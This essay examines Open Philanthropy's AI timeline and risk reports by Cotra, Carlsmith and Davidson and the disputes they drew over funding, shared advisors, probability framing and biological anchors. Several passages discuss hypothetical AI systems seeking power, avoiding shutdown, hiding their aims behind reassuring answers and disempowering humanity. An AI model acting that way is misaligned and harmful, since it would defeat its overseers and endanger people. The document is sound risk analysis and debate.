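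Another commenter in the LessWrong thread wrote that, as far as they could tell, most of the foundation's money for AI safety was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than the reports' central figures. A foundation that chose grants assuming AI was more than 30 years away, with a risk below 10%, would have run a very different program.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a grant does ten times as much good if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as it does if AI arrives later. If early arrival has a probability of 15%, it contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units of expected benefit, and later arrival contributes 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. Almost two-thirds of the grant's expected value then comes from an outcome that will probably not occur.

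| Probability of arrival by 2036 | Share of the grant's value that comes from early arrival |
|---|---|
| 25% (top of Cotra's range before her research) | 77% |
| 15% (top of her range afterward) | 64% |
| 8% (Davidson's central estimate) | 47% |
| 2% (Cotra's conservative settings) | 17% |

Before Cotra's research, a funder in this position would already plan mainly for early arrival, and the research would not change that. Even with Davidson's figure, early arrival would account for nearly half the value. The plan would change only if research produced an estimate close to 2%, or if the advantage of acting on early scenarios were much smaller than tenfold.

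Karnofsky likewise said that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed to him plenty to justify urgent action. Between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time on what the foundation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He compared himself to a trader, who needs to know whether to buy a stock and how to hedge but puts much less work into estimating the full range of its future prices. He also doubted that copying the people with the shortest timelines would have led to better grants. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less work on policy, and some wanted the foundation to give money away as fast as it could.

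Karnofsky's 2016 post, a document from the period, supports these recollections about timing. In it, he wrote explicitly that AI ranked as highly as it did because of what might happen within 20 years. The case on danger relies more on memory. The commenter who described where the money went had found Carlsmith's low estimate "silly at the time" and thought most of the staff making AI risk grants held higher ones, but acknowledged having offered no evidence on this point comparable to the 2016 post. Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, provides one example in *lukeprog's quick takes*, where he wrote that his personal view since 2010 had been far grimmer than the cautious phrasing common in effective altruism.

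People in the foundation's wider circle also seem to have expected AI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, had that impression of the people around Open Philanthropy, including some close advisers who in 2017 thought AI was 10 to 20 years away. His colleague Toby Ord still had the results of an exercise from the same year, in which eight people, many of them well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew their forecasts without seeing one another's. Their median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. The institute received money from the foundation but did not decide how the foundation spent its money, so Ord's record is evidence of the opinions the foundation's staff would have heard, not of what they concluded.

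None of this proves that Yudkowsky misremembered his conversations. Staff could have told an applicant that the reports were representative while their colleagues chose grants with earlier dates in mind. Other considerations also affected his institute's funding. One commenter recalled a public write-up in which the foundation considered giving it between $500,000 and $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount because of what a larger grant would signal. If so, the foundation kept the grant two-thirds below the maximum out of concern about reputation, not because of any estimate of timelines or risk.

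#### What they said about purpose

If the reports did not determine the grants, the foundation may have published them to improve public discussion, as the former Berkeley researcher thought. The researcher did not recall any effort to promote the conclusions. Staff had worried that grantees would adopt the foundation's opinions, and one staff member had refused to tell the researcher their view on one point for that reason, which the researcher found frustrating.

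Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had disagreed with parts of the reports, saw them as earnest attempts to work out what was true and "put their reasoning in public to let others engage." He granted that the authors' jobs at a big funder complicated matters, but thought it much more important that the reasoning was public at all.

Yudkowsky agreed that the staff had been earnest. But he argued that it is very hard to form beliefs about AI without being swayed by what funders and friends will find acceptable, and that the foundation hadn't recognized how hard it was. He called the resulting beliefs self-serving.

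Reports written to justify large AI grants after the fact should make AI look close and dangerous, but Yudkowsky thought these reports made it look too distant and too safe. A moderate estimate could still help a funder that wanted academics to take it seriously, and Cotra said she was writing for skeptical academics. But her estimate for 2036 fell during the research, and there is no sign that she chose the lower figure because it would be easier to accept.

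#### How the defense supports another complaint

The replies weaken Yudkowsky's claim that the reports led to bad grants. If staff were planning for AI within 20 years and for a risk well above 5%, then a median of 2050 did not lead them to fund slow research for a distant future. But then the reports' headline figures were not the basis for the grants, and a critic who refuted Cotra's median in 2021 would have refuted a number that grantmakers were barely using.

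They instead used the chance of early arrival. Cotra's report covers that too, but she told 80,000 Hours that her method was more reliable for the median than for either end of the range, so the report was weakest on the part of the forecast that mattered most for spending. Carlsmith's report has a similar gap, since a reader could not follow the reasoning behind his later increase to more than 10% or the higher estimates of colleagues who made grants.

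Some of the missing reasoning may have stayed private on purpose. An anonymous participant in the discussion remembered a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom the foundation worked closely with or treated as senior advisors on AI. The hosts took short timelines seriously but asked the audience not to repeat this. They feared that other people would hear that AI was important and rush to build it, without hearing that it was dangerous. The worry was serious, but this is only one person's recollection. If it is accurate, important people near the foundation were still keeping their views on timing private two years after Karnofsky had conceded that his case rested on undocumented conversations.

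#### The search for a changed budget

The simplest proof that the reports were a real test would be a decision that one of them changed. For example, the foundation might have cut AI's share of the budget after Cotra's estimate came out below her colleagues' guesses, or moved money from slow projects to fast ones after Davidson argued that AI could go from moderately to extremely capable in a few years. Yudkowsky had asked specifically about control over money, but none of the main replies named such a decision. The commenter who made the most detailed case about funding relied on Karnofsky's 2016 post, which predates all the reports.

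The grant totals can't show whether the reports influenced funding. Single large grants change the totals so much that a shift in direction after September 2020 would be hard to see, and even harder to trace to a document. The lack of a publicly named decision doesn't prove that the reports influenced none, since staff could have used them in internal budget discussions without saying so in public.

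Cotra told Filan that finding no plausible case for transformative AI within 30 years would probably have changed the foundation's approach. The researchers' findings were far from that. The foundation would have done much the same thing whether the estimate for 2036 was 8%, 15% or 25%, and it had good reasons to expect an answer in that range before Cotra started.

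## Shared assumptions and motivated framing

The estimates may have matched Open Philanthropy's expectations because the evidence supported them. But the researchers also knew one another, read much the same things and took some inputs from the same few advisors, so they might have agreed even if they were wrong. Another group of critics objects to how the reports posed their questions. The way an author breaks a question into parts can greatly change the answer, even if every sentence is true. Some critics think the foundation's staff broke up their questions in a way that exaggerates the danger, and others think it understates the danger.

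### Advisors and inputs in common

Agreement is weaker evidence when people share a source than when they reach their views independently. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful AI is coming soon, and an advisor is twice as likely to say "soon" if that is true as if it is false. Hearing "soon" from one such advisor should raise the reader's estimate to 67%, and hearing it from three who worked separately should raise it to 89%. If the second and third are only repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 67%.

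Karnofsky's technical advisors in 2016 were also his friends. Cotra did not reuse their exercise, but she did use one advisor's judgment directly in her report. In a passage quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, she discusses Katja Grace's survey of algorithmic progress in six fields. Cotra chose not to examine the survey in detail, partly because little of it dealt with machine learning. She relied on "Paul", evidently Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised the foundation. He knew the results and thought they were consistent with the required computation halving every 13 to 36 months.

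In the simplified calculation for Cotra's medium horizon, the crossing comes in 2045. If progress had no ceiling, a halving time of 13 months would bring it forward to about 2037, and one of 36 months would delay it to about 2047. Cotra also had a published study with a halving time of 16 months, but she assumed slower progress, with halving times of two to three and a half years. Christiano's opinion therefore gave her a reason not to read a source that a stranger might have read, but it did not pull her toward an early date.

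The reports also relied on one another. Cotra used Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, and Carlsmith then drew on the foundation's timeline research when he estimated a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would be possible by 2070. A reader who treats Cotra's forecast and Carlsmith's first premise as independent evidence that powerful AI is likely this century counts some of it twice.

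Some of the same people had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its 2017 write-up of the OpenAI grant that Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Moskovitz was an early investor. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and Carlsmith announced late that year that he was leaving the foundation to work there too.

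Carlsmith's move came more than four years after his report, so it is poor evidence about what influenced him in 2021. It is also unclear which conclusion a company like Anthropic would have wanted from him. A developer gains if investors believe that AI will soon be powerful, but it may lose if governments believe that AI could disempower humanity. The ties matter more for what they imply about the advisors, some of whom were building the technology that their opinions helped make a priority. They could have been right about AI's prospects and also more optimistic about their own field than outsiders would be.

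### Criticism of the network

Existential risk researchers have themselves argued against their field's shared assumptions. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that the field's existing methods were not fit for purpose and might increase harm. When they published the paper, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, two of the field's main institutions.

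Cremer and Kemp mainly criticized what they called the "Techno-Utopian Approach". In the 2024 book version, they say this approach defines existential risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value rather than, more simply, as human extinction. They argue that this definition depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share, and that it suits the interests of elites who are helping to create the risks.

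Carlsmith's sixth premise, that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, gives a rough test of this criticism because it is largely a question of values. He put it at 95%. The median among the nine original reviewers who gave a clear figure was 90%, and even Thorstad, the most skeptical about the overall risk, answered 98%. The superforecasters, who had fewer links to the field, ended at 40%. This fits the suspicion that people in the network shared a view about values that outsiders would dispute. However, replacing Carlsmith's 95% with 40% lowers his overall estimate only modestly, from about 5% to about 2%.

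*Doing EA Better* (2023) complains more broadly that the effective altruism movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, such as a suggestion to rate some project 12% higher, but resists "deep" criticism of its basic methods or prominent members. Around ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, contributed to it anonymously, saying they feared for their careers and future grants. They described Open Philanthropy's role in funding much of the field as almost "hegemonic". They also reported that several senior figures had tried to stop Cremer and Kemp from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders.

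One of their examples is an entry to a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Its pseudonymous author warned about conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry won no prize, and Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed soon afterward.

Anonymous testimony is hard to check, and the contributors did not accuse Open Philanthropy of threatening anyone. But even without threats, some researchers will not write a certain kind of criticism if they expect to lose a grant over it, and the foundation may take their silence for agreement. Carlsmith's questionnaire could correct this only in part. It made it easy for a reviewer to replace Carlsmith's 40% with 15%, which is a shallow criticism in this sense, but harder to argue that nobody should assign such probabilities at all.

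In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad why effective altruists had turned toward the distant future. He offered what he called a decent argument, that the future could contain so many people that influencing it matters enormously. He also traced many of the ideas to transhumanists, who had long been interested in space settlement and radical technology, but cautioned that this origin does not mean the ideas lack arguments.

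In an interview for the podcast *Into AI Safety*, recorded in October 2025, Thorstad said he had grown frustrated with being asked to respond to forum posts and online chats. He wanted serious papers that had passed peer review at good journals. When he decided around 2021 to answer the more extreme worries about AI, he chose the "singularity hypothesis", the idea that machine intelligence will improve itself at an accelerating rate. Established philosophers had defended it in enough detail for him to respond, though he did not think it was the most popular argument at the time. An academic who applies this standard will leave much of the network's reasoning unexamined because it appears in other forms.

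#### How much the shared background matters

Defenders of the reports can answer that people in the network disagreed widely. Reviewers with ties to the foundation gave estimates from nearly zero to above 77%. The network also employed some of its own critics. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that his contract at the Global Priorities Institute required him to spend half his time on longtermism, and he spent much of it arguing against the idea. In any case, whether a premise is true doesn't depend on who believes it. Climate scientists also tend to have similar educations and politics, but that doesn't refute their temperature records.

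This is a good answer where the authors wrote down their premises. But people can disagree about numbers while sharing a method. Daniel Kokotajlo expected powerful AI by about 2030 when Cotra's median was 2050, yet he confirmed in the 2025 discussion that he saw his forecasts as building directly on hers. If computing power is a poor guide to when powerful AI will arrive, both forecasts are wrong for the same reason, despite the 20-year gap between them.

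The reports also did not replace the network's conversations as a source for what people believed. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the standard argument for catastrophe and listed the holes she saw in it. Her list is another example of open dissent by someone who knew the field well. Carlsmith's report had been public for 16 months, but she wrote that her outline of the argument came from "countless conversations in the AI risk community" and various reading.

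### Thorstad's objection to the missing step

Thorstad mainly objects that Carlsmith's report makes a catastrophe look more likely than its arguments justify. The disagreement is about "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things, such as money, influence and survival, are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek them. Thorstad's 2026 paper separates three claims that people often treat as one.

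| Claim | What it means for AI | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realization | Power would help many kinds of AI systems achieve their goals | Money would help most people |
| Goal pursuit | Many kinds of AI systems are likely to seek power | Most people work for pay |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | Many kinds of AI systems are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control | Very few people try to rule the world |

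Carlsmith's conclusion needs something like the third claim, but Thorstad thinks the usual arguments mainly support the first. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. An argument for catastrophe has to show that the system would care so little about the consequences that it would find disempowering everyone acceptable.

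The usual way to fill this gap is to argue that developers will build misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals people did not intend. Thorstad replies that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires systems that place very little value on not disempowering people, or that value something else enough to outweigh that.

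Thorstad doubts the standard examples show anything so extreme. In one, researchers rewarded a simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He thinks systems trained on a large share of human writing are much less likely to make such mistakes. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

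The exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence for Thorstad's conclusion. It shows that a model can recognize a monstrous plan, but under Carlsmith's argument a system could understand perfectly what people want and still care about something else. Thorstad notes that a system aiming to disempower people would have no reason to tell them so. Such a system would be expected to give a reassuring answer when asked directly about its plans.

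His point about the missing step is stronger. Carlsmith asked readers to estimate how hard it is to build safe systems and then how likely unsafe ones are to cause great damage. A reader can give both estimates without considering why a system that finds power useful would seek so much of it. If that step is doubtful, leaving it out of the six premises will tend to make the estimates too high.

Still, Carlsmith does not need a claim as strong as Thorstad's third. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that *some* of the systems in use seek power in harmful ways. Banks need guards because a few people would rob them, even though most never would. The fifth premise then addresses whether a few dangerous systems could overcome everyone else, including the well-behaved systems. Thorstad has an answer to this, since he gave that premise only 0.5% in his review, but his answer depends on the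 balance of power between systems as well as on their motives.

Thorstad also criticizes mathematical attempts to prove that AI systems will seek power. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows, roughly, that for most ways of assigning values to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which usually means not letting anyone shut it down. Thorstad objects that counting possible values does not show which values a system is likely to have. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. Training is supposed to make some values much more probable than others, and the theorem does not account for it.

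### How dividing a claim lowers the estimate

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought Carlsmith's format pushed the answer in the opposite direction. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called the report clear and well reasoned, and agreed that the risk was at least 5%. But he thought that figure was much too low, partly because of what he called the "multi-stage fallacy".

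Suppose someone thinks a new bridge has a 70% chance of opening on time. A friend asks them to divide the claim into stages, such as foundations, towers, deck and inspection, and to estimate the chance that each finishes on time if the earlier ones did. The claim has not changed, so the estimates should still multiply to 70%. But if the person finds 70% a comfortable answer and gives it for every stage, the result depends on how many stages the friend chose.

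| Number of stages | Result if every stage gets 70% | What each stage would need for a result of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 84% |
| 3 | 34% | 89% |
| 6 | 12% | 94% |

Answering 94% six times in a row feels overconfident, even though it is the only consistent choice if the stages are equally likely. So people who want to seem reasonable will tend to give estimates that are too low.

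The later stages deserve high estimates because the same cause often affects all of them. Suppose the builder is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good builder has a 90% chance of finishing each stage on time while a bad one has a 10% chance. Before work starts, each stage has a 50% chance of finishing on time, and multiplying the chances for six stages gives 1.6%. The true chance of finishing all six on time is about 27%, because once the first few stages have gone well, the builder is almost certainly a good one and the chance for each remaining stage is close to 90%.

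Soares gave the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and estimated his chance of winning it at about 2%. Whatever got Trump through the early stages was likely to help him with the rest.

If people assign about 50% to every step, a three-step argument gives 12.5% and a six-step argument gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. Soares's own quick estimates for a three-step version of the argument multiplied to 77%. His estimates for all six of Carlsmith's premises then multiplied to 69%, so the extra steps lowered his result by eight points even though he was watching for the effect.

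#### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith did not accept that long arguments are always misleading, because some claims require many separate things to happen. His example was the claim that someone will win the lottery and, soon afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought that dividing an argument into as many parts as it really has takes judgment. The argument for AI risk seemed to need at least three parts, since powerful AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be difficult, and people have to fail at it.

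He had also tried a three-premise version in an appendix to his report, and it gave about 5% as well. If the number of steps had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one. A suspicious reader could reply that he already had 5% in mind and chose probabilities to match. The number would then have come from an overall judgment rather than from the multiplication, but it is not obviously wrong to start with such a judgment and check it against the parts.

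Carlsmith moved toward Soares on one point. He said he was thinking of raising his probability for the fifth premise, because if AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, it may go on to disempower everyone. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% would have taken his total to just over 10%, roughly his estimate by May 2022. He did not say whether this was how he reached that estimate.

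The effect may also help explain why the superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% was five times the product of their medians, although combining medians alone could have produced some of that gap. A reader who saw only the product would have thought they were far less worried than they said.

The same multiplication can also hide low risks. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that low-risk worlds are more likely than people had believed once uncertainty is treated properly. Suppose an argument has two premises, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. Multiplying their averages of 50% gives a risk of 25%. But there is only a one in four chance that both are at 90%, which would make the risk 81%. Otherwise the risk is 9% or less. The average is still 25%, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to change its mind. But this spread matters to a funder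 choosing between projects, because some are useful only if the risk turns out to be high.

### Catastrophe or safety as the starting point

Eli Lifland, the forecaster among Carlsmith's reviewers, objected to Carlsmith's question of how a catastrophe might come about. He preferred to ask how the world could reach a state in which a catastrophe was very unlikely, much as a board-game player looks for positions from which they can expect to win. The two questions should in principle give consistent answers, but he thought Carlsmith's made people underestimate the risk.

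His reason was the number of people who might build dangerous systems. Safety requires that no developer release such a system, but people imagining how a catastrophe begins tend to picture one system and ask whether it would go wrong. If 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all 20 avoid it is 36%. Lifland kept Carlsmith's six premises but gave four of them higher probabilities, and reached 30%.

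Soares made a similar point with an argument in which survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes safety seriously. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not his own estimates. He wanted to show that an outcome tends to look less likely when it is split into more steps, as Carlsmith had done with catastrophe.

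Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but questioned whether survival needs all three conditions, since people might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years or get by with a mediocre research culture. He told Lifland that asking about a good future would bring in too many other issues, including other risks and the misuse of safe AI. He agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need to stop every developer from releasing a dangerous system.

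Neither starting point is neutral, so the best protection is to try both and see whether the answers agree. Carlsmith restated his premises positively in the appendix, but Soares pointed out that this only turned a list of things that must all go wrong into a list of things of which at least one must go right. The calculation was the same, so it gave the matching answer of about 95%.

### The dispute over biological anchors

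Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report in a long essay on LessWrong in December 2021. He thought its method had failed before and would fail again. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used an estimate of the brain's computing power to suggest that machines would match it by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that a figure for one is a poor guide to the other. He also argued that the computing power needed depends on what researchers know. They might need far less than the brain uses if they had enough insight, but otherwise no amount they could afford would help. He expected the decisive insights to come from methods nobody had yet invented, so he saw no use in calculating how much computing power the methods of 2020 would need.

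Karnofsky replied later that month, accepting that a new method might produce transformative AI much sooner. He said he used the report to set rough bounds on the date rather than pick a year. He reasoned that if existing methods would probably work once computation became cheap enough, better methods could only bring the date forward. He also called the report the biggest influence on his view of timing that did not depend on trusting other people. That is a real change from 2016, when he thought the public evidence alone could not justify his view, though his wording implies that some of his confidence still came from trust.

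His reply works well against someone who is sure that AI is a century away, but less well against Yudkowsky, who objected to what people did with the median. A report that gives 2050 as its central estimate will lead many readers to plan for 2050, even if the foundation's leader reads it as closer to a latest likely date.

The writer Scott Alexander reviewed the exchange in 2022 and mildly sided with Cotra. He accepted that human designs usually come within a few orders of magnitude of nature's efficiency and that computing power drives progress fairly reliably. On that basis, he wrote in joking praise of the report, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it."

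There is little evidence for the first of these assumptions. The former Berkeley researcher who defended the report in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* shared Alexander's view of the dispute but called the evidence for a roughly constant gap between natural and human designs small and fragile. It came mainly from an eight-page document. The researcher suggested collecting more examples and repeating the comparison for the technology of 1950 or 2000, to see whether the gap stays the same across fields. Nobody had done this, and the researcher thought the people able to do it had better uses for their time. They still thought Cotra's method, though bad, was better than any other way of forecasting AI.

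Yudkowsky thought an honest "I don't know" would have been better. When people pressed him to say which way Cotra was wrong, he said her dates were too late. That answer has held up well, but he published no comparable model of his own that could be proved wrong. One participant in the 2025 discussion could find only informal statements to compare with her model, including a 2017 bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Yudkowsky had described the bet as not very serious.

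In the same discussion, he came closest to alleging motivated framing when he considered Kokotajlo's use of Cotra's approach. If one person can use it to get 2030 and another to get 2050, he asked, why not admit that "the intuition comes first" and that people then look for inputs to match? Because the inputs are partly subjective, people with different intuitions can't use Cotra's model to settle a disagreement. They can use it to identify which intuition they disagree about, though, and most earlier forecasts didn't make that possible.

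### Error and motive

Complaints of both exaggeration and understatement don't show that the reports were about right. Thorstad and Soares could both be right. Carlsmith might have left out a doubtful step, which would make his estimate too high, and also divided the argument in a way that made it too low. These errors might not be the same size, so the estimate could still be badly wrong.

A moderate estimate can also be a convenient one. Yudkowsky compared the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who, while others are urging people into the lifeboats, announces that his analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking within a week. In this view, 5% appealed to a funder who wanted to be taken seriously, because it was high enough to justify the grants but too low to sound alarmist. A number chosen for those reasons would be expected to draw attacks from both sides, so such attacks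 aren't evidence against this view.

Showing that a number would have been convenient does not show that anyone chose it for that reason. Soares and Yudkowsky made nearly the same technical objection to Carlsmith's report, but only Yudkowsky accused him of a motive. Soares thought Carlsmith was a careful author who had reached too low a number because of the report's format. Yudkowsky wrote that Carlsmith had committed a blatant fallacy "in order to conclude" that the risk was about 5%. Because the arithmetic is the same in both versions, we can't use it to decide which is right.

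Other evidence could show a motive. An author might try several ways of dividing a question and publish only the one that gave the preferred answer, or demand more proof for unwelcome premises than for welcome ones. A funder might hold back a finished report until its conclusion became acceptable. The timing of Davidson's takeoff report raises this last suspicion, because it suggested a much faster transition than Cotra's work had and came out about two months after ChatGPT made short timelines respectable. The former Berkeley researcher, who had seen some of the foundation's investigations firsthand, replied that these usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review. A large organization could hardly have noticed the change in mood, reversed a decision to suppress the report and prepared it for publication in two months.

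The evidence about Carlsmith also points mostly away from motivated framing. He published a shorter version of his argument and a positive one, invited a reviewer who was likely to attack the format, and replied to the attack in public. Cotra's wish to persuade skeptical academics, which she disclosed herself, is the clearest sign of a purpose that could have influenced how a report was presented.

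Yudkowsky's accusation, however, does not depend on anyone being dishonest. He blamed the people who select and reward researchers more than the researchers themselves, and suspected that grantees knew without being told which views would keep them funded. A foundation that hired only sincere people could still end up with a convenient set of opinions if it tended to hire those whose views it already found reasonable. Checking this would require records of which candidates and proposals Open Philanthropy turned down and why. The reports, spreadsheets and reviews it published all came from people it chose to hire or consult.

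## What outside challenge changed

Defenders of the reports can accept that the foundation chose everyone who worked on them and still claim a practical benefit. Once an author publishes a premise on which the conclusion depends, outsiders can find out what is wrong with it. This works only if the author states the premise clearly, someone disputes it, and the author responds. A good objection should then change an estimate or a funding decision. Several disputes over the reports led to a new estimate, but none clearly changed a budget.

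| Crux | Who disputed it | How the author responded | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training must use long, costly examples (Cotra) | Kokotajlo and others | Accepted much of the objection in 2022 | Her median, from 2050 to 2040 |
| Better algorithms halve the cost every two to three years (Cotra) | Several readers | Had already said she spent the least time on it | Other people's versions of her model |
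| AI's help with research can be left out (Cotra) | Davidson and others | Accepted the objection in 2022 | The model's median, from 2053 to 2043 |
| A trillion-dollar disaster would probably stop short of total disempowerment (Carlsmith) | Soares | Said he might change the probability | His total, perhaps for other reasons |
| AI that finds power useful may well seek it (Carlsmith) | Garfinkel and Thorstad | Replied to Garfinkel and later recast the argument | No published estimate |

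### Cotra's update

In August 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported this to effective altruists in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. One reader wanted the 15% figure added to the title because people might otherwise think they were safe until 2040.

Her main reason was that in 2020 she had required too much of the model, which she pictured doing almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research. If the field would otherwise need ten more years to build an AI scientist, systems that speed up its work tenfold would cut that to one year.

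The lower bar also meant that training would take less compute. Cotra had expected a transformative model to practice learning new skills from scratch, on tasks that each took hours or longer. An AI that programs can instead learn from the huge amount of existing code. She therefore thought it more likely that a much larger language model, trained on examples of about a second each, would be enough.

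She also found that her figure for how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was nearly ten times too low. Correcting it brings the crossing forward by a little under three years in the simplified calculation for the medium horizon.

Cotra credited the lower bar to discussions with the researcher Carl Shulman and with Christiano, and the cheaper training to discussions with Shulman and Kokotajlo. This is the best example of what the defenders describe, because she published her assumption about horizons, people disputed it, and she publicly changed her mind. But these critics already had ties to the foundation. Christiano advised it, and Kokotajlo had reviewed Carlsmith's report for it.

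She acknowledged the social pressure on her. For two years, people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short, although she thought almost everyone else, including economists and machine learning researchers, would have said they were too short. She admitted she had been less curious about those outsiders' objections than she should have been. The criticism she heard now seems to have pushed her in the right direction, but the same people would probably have said much the same thing if it had been wrong.

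Cotra wrote that, in theory, the update meant giving AI more money relative to areas such as biosecurity. In practice it made no difference to funding, because the foundation had already wanted to spend more on AI but lacked the capacity to find and assess grants. She expected the update to affect her own behavior most, by making her more forceful when recruiting people to work on AI safety.

### The pace of algorithmic progress

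The update did not correct what turned out to be Cotra's most inaccurate input, her assumption that algorithms become about 30% more efficient each year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander cites Epoch AI's measurement of about 200%, which means efficiency triples each year. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an image recognition test on which researchers had already made the easy gains. Researchers later found much faster progress on harder tasks, including those at the frontier of AI.

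Readers had questioned this input. A critic writing as Nostalgebraist pointed out how little evidence supported it. A commenter on Cotra's update asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when newer data suggested one year. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organization Apollo Research also expected faster progress, and argued that she should have treated such inputs as uncertain instead of giving them single values. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's version of the model and got a median of 2030.

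A rough version of this correction, using the simplified calculation for the medium horizon, moves the crossing from 2045 to about 2033 if algorithms improve threefold every year. But they would then have to cut the original compute requirement about a millionfold, and Cotra had assumed a limit of a thousandfold, according to a passage quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. With that limit, the improvements would run out after about six years and the crossing would stay near 2045. The earlier date therefore depends on rejecting her limit as well as her rate, and a few years of fast progress are much better evidence about the rate than about the limit.

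When Crox's correction came out, many people had already concluded from ChatGPT and its successors that Cotra's date was too late, so the correction mostly explained a mistake they had noticed. Under Cotra's own settings, dates as early as many forecasters now expect had less than a 10% chance.

### How Kokotajlo and Davidson used the model

Kokotajlo supported Cotra's framework but disagreed with her inputs before she revised them. In comments quoted in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he urged people to start every discussion of timelines from her framework. He compared it to a real climate model, and most rival methods to drawing a line through past temperatures. He thought the computation needed with 2020 methods was much lower than she had estimated, and he worried that it would fall faster than she expected. His median forecast was around 2030.

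Another participant thought that Kokotajlo's models clearly did not build on Cotra's and found it strange that he credited her. Kokotajlo knows best what influenced him, but he might have reached 2030 without her. He later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* puts his median forecast for the full automation of coding at 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

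Davidson's 2023 takeoff report accounted for the help AI would give to AI research before becoming transformative, which Cotra had mentioned only as an open question. If research consists of 100 equal tasks and people move to whatever AI cannot yet do, the same staff can work about 1.25 times as fast once AI handles 20 tasks, twice as fast at 50, and ten times as fast at 90. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late. The speedup would be smaller in practice because experiments also need computing power, which extra labor does not provide.

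Adding this feedback moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043. The former Berkeley researcher in the 2025 discussion thought its absence was the main reason Cotra's date was too late. Alexander's account is more convincing for the years so far, since he found that AI's work on its own development had barely begun to have an effect, though the feedback may matter more in the years ahead. A colleague made this correction, so it is better evidence that a written model is easy to improve than that outsiders improved it.

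### Carlsmith's revision

Carlsmith's note raising his estimate to more than 10% gives no reason and does not mention a reviewer.

Two earlier exchanges may have contributed to the revision. Kokotajlo had offered a quick check on the original 5%. If there is at least a 10% chance that the relevant AI systems arrive by 2035, and arrival that early would lead to catastrophe half the time, the risk is already 5% before counting the following 35 years. Carlsmith did not accept the 50%, but he conceded more to Soares on the fifth premise. A reviewer could therefore have prompted the revision, but so could a year of fast progress in AI.

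### Garfinkel's response

Carlsmith had listed Garfinkel's 2020 interview among the objections he wanted to address, so Garfinkel was well placed to judge the report. In his review, Garfinkel praised it as much clearer than almost all other writing on risks from misaligned AI. He also found it balanced, writing that it did not argue for one conclusion "in a lawyer-like way". The discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his mind the most.

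Garfinkel still put the overall risk at 0.4%. He was least convinced by instrumental convergence, which Thorstad also disputes. He thought that talk of a system's "objectives" made harmless behavior sound harder to produce than it is. A human couch potato makes plans and understands why power is useful, but has no interest in taking over the world. Designing a system to behave that way by balancing objectives, each pursued to the extreme, would be like strapping thousands of rockets to an object and hoping it stayed still. He doubted that such a fragile balance explains why people like this don't seek power.

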